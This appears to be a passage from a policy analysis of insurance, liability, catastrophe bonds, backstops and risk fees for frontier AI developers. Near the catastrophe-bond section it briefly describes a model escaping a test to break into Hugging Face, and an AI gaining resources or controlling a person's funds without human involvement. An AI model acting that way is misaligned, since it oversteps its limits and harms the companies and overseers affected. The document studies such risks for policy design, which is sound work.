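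In comments with Arnold, Weil rejects a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance, but a cover requirement that scales with danger seems to need the same measurement. The best answer is that a minimum can be much less precise than a tax. A developer whose tax is set twice too high pays double what it should, whereas if the required cover is double what it should be, the insurer can still charge very little for the part it is unlikely to pay out.

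Required cover also can't exceed the most that insurers would sell. Weil told AXRP that no plausible insurance policy could pay for a million deaths, and even 10,000 would cost about $100 billion at the value US agencies put on a life. A developer whose model could kill a million people would therefore probably have to buy the same amount of cover as one whose model could kill 10,000.

### Trout's two mandates

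Trout compares two possible laws to show how much depends on their details.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide range, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers must cover attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and similar threats |
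| Insurers allowed | Almost any, including captives | Only financially strong ones, and no pure captives |
| Likely shortage of cover | No | Yes |

Trout expects the broad law to change little. Several insurers would compete to sell the policies, partly to collect claims data, and would put only modest effort into assessing each customer. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Insurance insiders told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above roughly $100 million, so policies near that size might get little scrutiny. The largest developers would insure themselves through pure captives.

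The broad law would still help with everyday harm because, as Trout acknowledges, it would push insurers to state clearly whether ordinary policies cover AI and to sell separate cover where they don't. A hospital or a small software company might value that more than anything in the narrow law.

The narrow law requires more cover than insurers are likely to sell. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects to find no sellers for cover much above $500 million. These figures come from conversations, not actual offers, but they are consistent with the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025.

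Trout wants to use the shortage to create a new kind of insurer. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, which could borrow their engineers to assess risks. If they didn't, the government would set up a joint underwriting association, a pool through which the state makes ordinary insurers share a risk that none of them wants. Cover from the pool would cost substantially more, so the developers would have good reason to prefer the mutual.

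Barring captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover) is essential to this plan. If Google and Microsoft could insure themselves, their premiums would not support the new insurer, and smaller developers might find nobody to sell them cover. Trout would also reject a rule that let developers hold a minimum amount of money instead of buying cover.

Requiring the richest developers to carry insurance would add little to the compensation available to victims. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in 2026, so a $2 billion policy would add less than 2% to what its victims might collect. The case for making such a company insure therefore rests on what the insurer would do before an accident, and there is much less evidence for that benefit.

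### Three developers

This example applies two simple rules to three imaginary developers. The size rule uses the thresholds in the state laws, and requires $2 billion of cover from any developer that has more than $500 million in revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The capability rule requires $2 billion of cover for each dangerous ability that testers find, whoever owns the model. The example assumes that cover costs 8% of the limit, the middle of Trout's range, and that someone will sell it, which is optimistic.

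| | Small firm, weak model | Small firm, dangerous model | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | $20 million | $50 billion |
| Assets | $50 million | $50 million | $100 billion |
| Training operations | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Dangerous abilities | None | Pathogen design | Pathogen design, hacking |
| Cover under the size rule | None | None | $2 billion |
| Cover under the capability rule | None | $2 billion | $4 billion |
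| Premium under the capability rule | None | $160 million | $320 million |

Both rules exempt the small firm with the weak model, the kind of company legislators usually want to protect, but only the size rule exempts the small firm with the dangerous model. If that model caused a $2 billion disaster, victims would recover at most the firm's $50 million, or 2.5% of their losses. The size rule is a poor way to compensate victims because it exempts this firm while requiring insurance from the large firm, which could pay the whole $2 billion itself.

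The capability rule would guarantee the victims' $2 billion, but the small firm can't pay a premium eight times its revenue. It would have to remove the dangerous ability, sell itself to a larger company or close. The large firm would pay 0.6% of its revenue, and could save $160 million a year by making its model useless for pathogen design. Under the size rule, that work would not change how much cover it had to buy.

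A size rule is easier to defend if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, because it then captures most of the risk with little testing. It becomes harder to defend as distillation and better training methods spread those abilities to smaller firms. A legislature could use computing power to decide which models must be tested, then set the cover according to the findings. Small specialised models would need another trigger, such as training on sensitive biological data.

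### Small developers and sudden jumps

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) discusses the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's argument that liability rules that vary by state would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Compulsory insurance could add to that disadvantage, since the large firm in the example pays twice as much for cover as the small firm but earns 2,500 times as much.

Trout suggests that if a mandate covered smaller developers, their required cover could depend on how much they do. If the small firm needed $5 of cover for each dollar of revenue, its $100 million of cover would cost $8 million a year, still 40% of its revenue. The approach also makes more sense for dangers that grow with the number of customers. An AI agent that makes costly mistakes will make more of them with a million customers than with a thousand, but a single malicious customer is enough if a model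 can design a pathogen.

Weil argues, more bluntly, that if a developer can't afford the premium for what it is doing, the system is working, because it steers the developer away from activities that cost society more than they are worth. Suppose the small firm's model is worth $20 million a year to society, and the disaster it might cause would cost $1 trillion. Closing the firm is right only if the yearly chance of that disaster is above 1 in 50,000, but the $160 million premium would close it even if the chance were lower. Weil's argument is sound if premiums match the risk, but a premium that mostly reflects the insurer's uncertainty could close a company whose benefits outweigh its risk.

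A revenue threshold can also discourage growth. Under the size rule, a developer of frontier models with $499 million of revenue pays nothing, while one with $501 million pays $160 million. A company near the threshold might turn away customers or delay a product to stay below it. A legislature could instead phase in the requirement, with $4 of cover for each dollar of revenue above $500 million, up to a maximum of $2 billion. The developer with $501 million would then need $4 million of cover, costing $320,000, and the full requirement would apply at $1 billion of revenue.

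A capability rule is harder to smooth. A model that just passes a pathogen test may be no more dangerous than one that just fails it, but its developer would pay $160 million a year more. Raising the cover gradually with the score would remove the jump, but is justified only if a model that scores 60 is more dangerous than one that scores 50.

### Published weights and foreign developers

Under Weil's scheme, an insurer would reassess the risk if a developer published a model's weights. The insurer would presumably charge more, because nobody can recall the copies. But the copies might circulate for ten years, and the policy would cover only one of them. If the developer went out of business in the second year, nobody would pay the premiums for the years that remained.

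A law could make the publisher buy several years of cover before release. At $160 million a year, ten years would cost $1.6 billion before any discount for paying early. Google could afford that, but universities and most non-profit groups could not. New York's original law avoided the problem by exempting accredited universities doing academic research. An exemption would protect useful research, but a model that can design pathogens is no safer when a university publishes it. For such models, compulsory cover would work much like a ban on publication by everyone except the richest companies.

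The law could make anyone who alters a published model responsible for the altered version. New York's method of counting computing power is a step toward this, since it adds the power used for modifications to the power used in the original training. But a criminal who removes a model's safeguards will not buy insurance.

Crowell & Moring say that the three state laws, as written, apply to any developer whose models are available to users in those states, even if it is based abroad. An insurance mandate with the same scope would give developers less reason to move abroad, because they would still need cover to sell to Americans. Weil warns that strict liability in one country could drive development elsewhere, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments.

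Insurance could make some of those treaties less necessary. If a foreign developer had to buy its policy from an insurer with assets in the United States, victims could collect there. The government could also forbid American businesses to buy access to uninsured models. These measures would work fairly well against a company that wanted American customers, but they would do little about one that put its model online for free and nothing about a foreign military.

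### An insurer's veto

Trout's scheme is partly meant to let a sole insurer shut down a developer, but Trout calls halting all AI development for lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory".

The law could prevent that by lowering the requirement to whatever insurers will sell at a reasonable price, as the rules for rocket launches do. Insurers would then decide how much protection the public got. If they offered only $500 million at a reasonable price, a $2 billion requirement would fall to $500 million. A joint underwriting association would avoid this, because the state could make insurers supply the full amount. But insurers might then have to cover a developer they considered reckless, and could respond only by raising the price or imposing conditions.

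A developer that thought a refusal of cover was unfair would also want to appeal. Whoever heard the appeal would have to decide whether the model was safe enough to insure, so the government would need the expertise that Weil hoped to leave to insurers, though perhaps less of it, since it would review only a few disputed cases.

### Insurance and direct regulation

Trout takes seriously the danger that private oversight will displace public regulation, leaving the government without staff who understand AI, but replies that private oversight and public regulation can help each other. Car insurers, for example, backed the airbag and then lobbied the government to require it. The threat of government action can also make private rules more effective.

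Insurers might instead lobby to keep their customers' liability low. Trout answers that victims' lawyers lobby too, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of American tort reform in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These points are only partly reassuring for frontier AI, because a mutual owned by a few of the world's richest companies would share its owners' interest in weak liability law and could draw on their money and political contacts.

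Weil would keep public oversight for the extreme risks that premiums don't reflect. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. Regulators would then at least see the insurers' findings, including evidence about disasters too large for the policy to cover.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers who report to federal overseers. It succeeds a draft called the Great American AI Act. Weil says that linking this system to insurance would require only an amendment. The amendment would have to settle how much cover developers need, which catastrophes insurers may not exclude and whether captive insurers count. Congress would have to pass the amended bill before the session ends in January 2027 or start again.

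## Who pays above the limit of private insurance

Trout estimates that the most private insurance any one company can get is about $20 billion. In 2023, American property and casualty insurers together held about $1.1 trillion more than they owed. That surplus has to back all their policies, including those on houses, cars and factories, and Trout estimates the combined limits of those policies at roughly $30 trillion to $45 trillion. A single trillion-dollar AI claim would leave almost none of the surplus for other policyholders.

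Frontier developers have far less insurance than the $20 billion ceiling. OpenAI reportedly had $300 million of cover in 2025. Trout and colleagues think that cover for businesses' AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate. They expect a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without overwhelming them. If an AI disaster cost as much as Hurricane Katrina, about $125 billion, most of the money would have to come from sources other than private insurance.

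| Arrangement | Who pays | When | The responsible developer's remaining reason to take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual owned by developers | All its members | Mostly before an accident | Its own premium, and pressure from other members |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer, then its rivals | After an accident | It loses everything it has before its rivals pay |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | They put up the money beforehand | Its cover costs more if assessors think it unsafe |
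| Government backstop | Taxpayers | After an accident | The part of the loss it bears before the government pays |
| Risk fee charged by the state | Each developer, then taxpayers if the fees fall short | Before each training run | A lower fee for a lower risk |

### Rivals as insurers

Trout prefers the mutual for its effect on safety, but it would also provide money. Trout and colleagues do not expect ordinary insurers and reinsurers to supply most of the cover.

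A new mutual would have little money at first. If five developers each paid in $200 million a year, it would have $1 billion after one year and $5 billion after five, before expenses and investment income. A $5 billion accident in the first year would leave victims $4 billion short. To cover that gap, the members would have to put in much more capital at the start, buy reinsurance, or agree to pay extra after an accident, as the nuclear industry does through retrospective premiums.

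*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making such payments compulsory without requiring a mutual. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion to lose and a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $110 billion disaster. If the disaster happens, the developer pays $30 billion and goes bankrupt, and its four rivals pay $20 billion each. Victims are paid in full if the rivals have the money. The developer's incentive to prevent a disaster is the same as under ordinary liability, because it still loses all it has.

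Friedman worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or transfer its staff and technology to a less scrupulous owner. The law could therefore make rivals pay earlier, for instance once damages passed $5 billion. But the developer would then have less reason to be careful, because its expected loss would fall from $30 million a year to $5 million. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay, which would restore some of its incentive to be careful if it survived.

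The scheme's main attraction is that it would give rivals a reason to police each other. In the example, each rival expects to pay $20 million a year for the first developer's accidents. Suppose a precaution costing $50 million a year would halve the chance of the disaster.

| | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| The developer itself | $15 million |
| Each of its four rivals | $10 million |
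| All five together | $55 million |

No company would pay for the precaution on its own, but all five would gain if they shared the cost. Under ordinary liability, the rivals would save nothing, so they would have no reason to contribute. Friedman expects developers to make agreements of this kind, covering safety practices, outside audits and shared tools for keeping AI systems under control.

Five companies can negotiate more easily than 500, but they would first have to know that the danger existed. A developer has good reasons to hide its unreleased models from competitors, and shared liability does not give rivals a right to inspect them. Friedman would add an exemption from antitrust law so that developers could cooperate on safety. The exemption would need careful limits, because companies discussing when a model is safe to release are also discussing when to compete.

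Even with full access, the incentive could be weak. An expected cost of $20 million a year is trivial for a company that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars, and its managers may think the true figure is much lower. Friedman argues that if sharing the losses made companies careless, rivals would watch each other more closely. This works only if rivals can see the carelessness and believe it is dangerous.

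Friedman wants riskier developers to pay a larger share of the bill, and suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Because all three measure size, a developer that spent heavily on safety would owe as much as an equally large one that did not, unless the formula also included test results or audits.

Shared liability is therefore better for paying victims than for making developers supervise each other. It also depends on the ordinary liability rules, because rivals have no unpaid debt to cover if a court finds that the first developer was not negligent.

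### Catastrophe bonds

Investors hold far more money than insurers do, and catastrophe bonds let them take on insurance risk. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that frontier developers issue them as well.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover for three years:

1. The developer sets up a separate company to issue the bond.
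2. Investors pay that company $100 million, which it keeps in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a fixed percentage of the $100 million each year, much like an insurance premium.
4. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
5. If three years pass without one, the investors get their $100 million back.

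The proposal estimates the yearly payment from the expected loss, which it guesses to be 2% of the money at stake. Investors want several times that as a reward for taking a risk that nobody understands well:

*Yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*

At 12%, the developer would pay $12 million a year for cover with an expected loss of $2 million. This price is high, at six times the expected loss, though the upper insurer in the earlier example charged five times its own. Unlike with ordinary insurance, the money is already in the account, so victims need not worry that an insurer will fail.

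But investors must put up a dollar in advance for every dollar of cover the bonds provide, whereas an insurer can back many policies with the same capital. This makes the bonds expensive, and Trout and colleagues report that they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on AI bonds, together they would get about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even that is far below the $20 billion ceiling, so the bonds would mostly supplement private insurance rather than pay for losses above it.

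Investors also have a reason to avoid AI bonds that does not apply to hurricane bonds. A disaster bad enough to wipe out the bond would probably make AI shares fall too, so investors would lose on both at once. They could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that would cost extra.

To encourage safety, the proposal would raise or lower each developer's payment according to an independent index of its safety practices. A drop from 14% to 10% would save the developer in the example $4 million a year. The index does not exist yet, and building it would require the same tests, audits and access that insurers lack. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger was greater than developers had assumed. It might equally suggest that investors could not tell how great it was. Trout and colleagues similarly argue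 that bond prices cannot reveal much when developers know far more than the market does.

The contract has to define what counts as a catastrophe, which may be harder than pricing it. It could pay only after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but could leave victims and investors waiting for years. It could instead pay when AI-related losses across the industry exceed a set amount. Nobody would have to decide which developer was at fault, but a careless developer would get the same protection as a careful one.

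A parametric trigger, which depends on a measurable event, would pay fastest. The proposal on AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without human involvement. A reader who responded asked how this would work if the money was in a fund in the name of a person the AI controlled. The reader also asked about systems from several developers working together, and about an AI that helps someone get a biological weapon that the person then uses.

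The intrusion into Hugging Face would have triggered a bond that pays out when a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers. If the repairs had cost $5 million and the bond had released $100 million, it would have paid 20 times the damage. The contract could also require at least $1 billion of damage, but someone would then have to add up the damage and prove that a particular AI system had caused it. That might be possible for a cyberattack with good logs, but after an epidemic, investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used an AI model.

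AI Frontiers suggests combining the methods, so that a technical failure moves the money into a holding account and a court later decides who receives it. Victims would know the money existed, but they would still have to wait for the court.

### Terrorism insurance

Governments have often stepped in after private insurers withdrew. CSIS recounts that the Provisional IRA bombed the Baltic Exchange in London in April 1992 and Bishopsgate a year later. Reinsurers stopped covering British commercial property against terrorism, and in 1993 the government helped create Pool Re, a mutual that reinsures the insurers of such property. Insurers pay premiums into the pool before an attack, and the government covers losses beyond what the pool can pay. In 2018 Pool Re began to cover physical damage caused by terrorists' cyberattacks.

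The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Banks often require borrowers to hold insurance, so when terrorism cover disappeared, major building projects stopped. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including about $56 billion for deaths and property damage. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and think the loss of insurance made it worse, though they do not measure by how much.

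Under the Act, the Treasury secretary must first certify an event as terrorism. Each insurer then pays part of its own losses, and the federal government pays most of the rest. Suppose an insurer loses $500 million. If it bears the first $100 million and the government pays 80% of the remainder, the government owes $320 million. If such an attack has a 1% chance each year, this protection is worth $3.2 million a year.

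Insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's cover. The government can recover some of its money later through surcharges on insurance policies, but these fall on policyholders generally, including many who faced little risk. Trout and colleagues therefore call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They also credit it with persuading insurers to return to the market.

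The same subsidy would probably do more harm if it went to AI developers. The owner of an office tower can hire guards but has little influence over whether terrorists attack the city. A developer decides how thoroughly to test a model and whether to release it, so protecting it from the consequences directly affects the danger.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects to state-backed compensation for AI because the public would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. It adds that few scholars want the state to pay all of the compensation unless the state is closely involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

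Supporters of a government backstop usually reply that taxpayers are already exposed, because after a great disaster a government will help the victims and may rescue the industry as well. In 2024 Trout argued that no government could credibly promise otherwise. A formal scheme at least lets the government collect fees and set conditions before the disaster. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could require better security and more disclosure in return for protection. It could also give insurers summary results from classified tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which no private tester could produce. This is a good argument only for a backstop that charges fees.

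### A $30 billion loss

Most proposals for AI would use private money before government money. In April 2025 Stetler proposed three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest events. The nuclear industry's pool, by contrast, pays only after a very large accident. If the AI pool paid only for ordinary losses, the federal government would have to pay as soon as a catastrophe exceeded the private insurance.

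CSIS prefers the nuclear arrangement. For an AI version, it gives figures of about $500 million from private insurers and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. These figures are best treated as CSIS's suggestion. CSIS attributes them to the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, but that report gives figures of about $500 million and $13 billion for the nuclear scheme, and its AI diagram is only illustrative. CSIS says the amounts matter less than using industry money before public money.

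With a pool of $20 billion, private insurers would pay the first $0.5 billion of a $30 billion loss, the pool would pay the next $20 billion, and the government would pay the last $9.5 billion. Five developers sharing the pool's cost equally would pay $4 billion each, so the one that caused the accident would bear about 13% of the loss.

| Loss | Private insurers | Industry pool | Government | Government's share |
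|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $9.5 billion | 32% |
| $200 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $179.5 billion | 90% |

Insurers and developers pay nothing toward losses above $20.5 billion. The scheme would therefore give them a financial reason to prevent a $5 billion accident, but no further reason to stop a $30 billion accident from becoming a $200 billion one.

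Congress could reduce this problem by having the government pay victims first and then recover the money from the responsible developer, as the federal oil spill fund can. The government would lose money only when the developer could not repay it. Anthropic's $131 billion in 2026 would have covered the $9.5 billion many times over. But developers would object that having to repay the government removed the protection they were paying for, and investors might be less willing to fund them.

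The law would also have to define when the government's promise applies. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the combined losses must be and which official decides. Suppose one faulty AI model cost 10,000 businesses $3 million each. The losses would total $30 billion, but the official could certify them only by establishing that most had the same cause.

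CSIS would prepare the government backstop now but put it into effect only after a national incident database and a survey of gaps in cover show which losses are uninsurable. It argues that if private insurers can cover the losses, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. The government would spend no money in that case, but it would still bear the risk of having to pay, as with the free protection for nuclear operators.

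Waiting for records of small incidents will help to price other small incidents, but it may not help much to price a $30 billion loss. A government that waits for the first loss of that size will have to improvise. Congress could instead limit the guarantee to a few years and charge for it from the start.

### Premiums that work as a tax

The original American nuclear scheme charged operators a fee for the government's guarantee, calculated by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by a fixed rate. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running one more carefully.

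Trout proposed a different kind of fee in 2024. Every developer that trained a model above a set level of computing power would have to buy protection from the government, paying for each training run according to its risk of causing an uninsurable disaster. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. It charges a company for the harm it is likely to impose on others, which gives the company a financial reason to avoid choices that are bad for society.

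The fee for a training run depends heavily on the estimated risk. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a run that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of it should carry a fee of $100 million, while a run that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance should carry a fee of $10 billion. A large developer could afford the first fee, but the second might stop the project.

Trout doubts that a government agency could estimate the risk well, because developers know more about their own systems. A yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would therefore supply the probability of each kind of disaster, and the agency would estimate how much harm each would do. The survey would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to pay respondents for honest answers, even though nobody could check whether the answers were right.

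Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how other people will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than respondents predicted:

*Score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)*

Suppose 30% of experts say that a disaster has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, but respondents had predicted that 15% would say so. That answer is twice as common as predicted, so it earns a positive score. The opposite answer came from 70% of experts, fewer than the predicted 85%, so it earns a negative score.

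The method works because people tend to treat their own view as evidence that others share it, so they expect it to be more common than other people do. Answering honestly therefore seems to be their best choice. In theory, nobody can do better by lying as long as enough of the others are honest.

Developers would have a reason to lie, because low estimates would reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when the agency calculates that developer's own fee, but each developer could then gain by exaggerating the danger from its rivals. Trout's better safeguard is to have independent experts greatly outnumber developers in the survey. The scheme would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and stop participants from polling experts just before the official survey.

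These measures address dishonesty, but honest experts can still be wrong. Weather forecasters improve because they see every day whether it rained. Nobody has seen an AI disaster costing $10 trillion, so the survey would average the opinions of experts who have never had such feedback. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing, although the few existing studies support the theory. Weil and Arnold object to a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance, and that objection still applies.

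A survey might still be better than leaving the fee at zero, which is correct only if there is no danger. Developers could also learn from it which risks to reduce to lower their fees, but only if the agency judged each developer separately. Trout recommends tying the fee to computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. If the agency considered nothing else, it would repeat the mistake of charging reactors by the megawatt.

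Trout would spend part of the money on safety research, using a formula that gives more public money to projects that several developers support:

*Total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²*

If one developer gave a project $5 million, the government would add nothing. If five developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $20 million, for a total of $25 million. This rewards research useful to the whole industry. But there are so few developers that they could easily agree to support each other's favourite projects and collect the public money. Trout's plan would need strict rules against this too.

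### China's reserves

China's March 2026 guidelines call for a national system of publicly funded risk reserves to support specialised insurance in AI and other priority fields, including quantum technology and nuclear fusion. CSIS reports that the first trials will take place in the region around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south.

The aim is to speed up adoption. A factory that can insure a new AI system is more likely to buy it, and an insurer backed by a reserve is more likely to offer the policy. Trout's fee would have the opposite effect, by making the most dangerous training runs more expensive. A reserve could also encourage safety if insurers had to inspect their customers before drawing on it, but a government that wants rapid adoption has a reason to keep the price low and the conditions lenient.

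The contrast with American proposals is limited, because CSIS also presents a federal backstop partly as a way to speed up adoption and keep pace with China. If the American and Chinese governments both treated cheap insurance as industrial support, each might hesitate to charge its own developers the full price of the risk.

### Extinction

No insurance or liability scheme can compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Trout accepts that governments, like companies, could not pay the damages from such a disaster.

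The risk fee is the only arrangement in this section that could charge a developer for the chance of extinction, because the developer pays it before anything happens. For that risk, the fee would be purely a tax. Mutuals, bonds and backstops could help only indirectly. Trout and colleagues hope that covering lesser catastrophes with similar causes would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible where the same precaution, such as better containment of models during tests, prevents both.

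Setting the fee would be extremely difficult. If the government valued each of the world's roughly 8 billion people at $10 million, as US agencies value American lives, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A training run with a one in a million chance of causing it should then carry a fee of $80 billion. At one in a billion, the fee would be $80 million. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Those estimates cover AI as a whole, so they give an agency almost no help in deciding whether the fee for a particular training run should be closer to $80 million or $80 billion.
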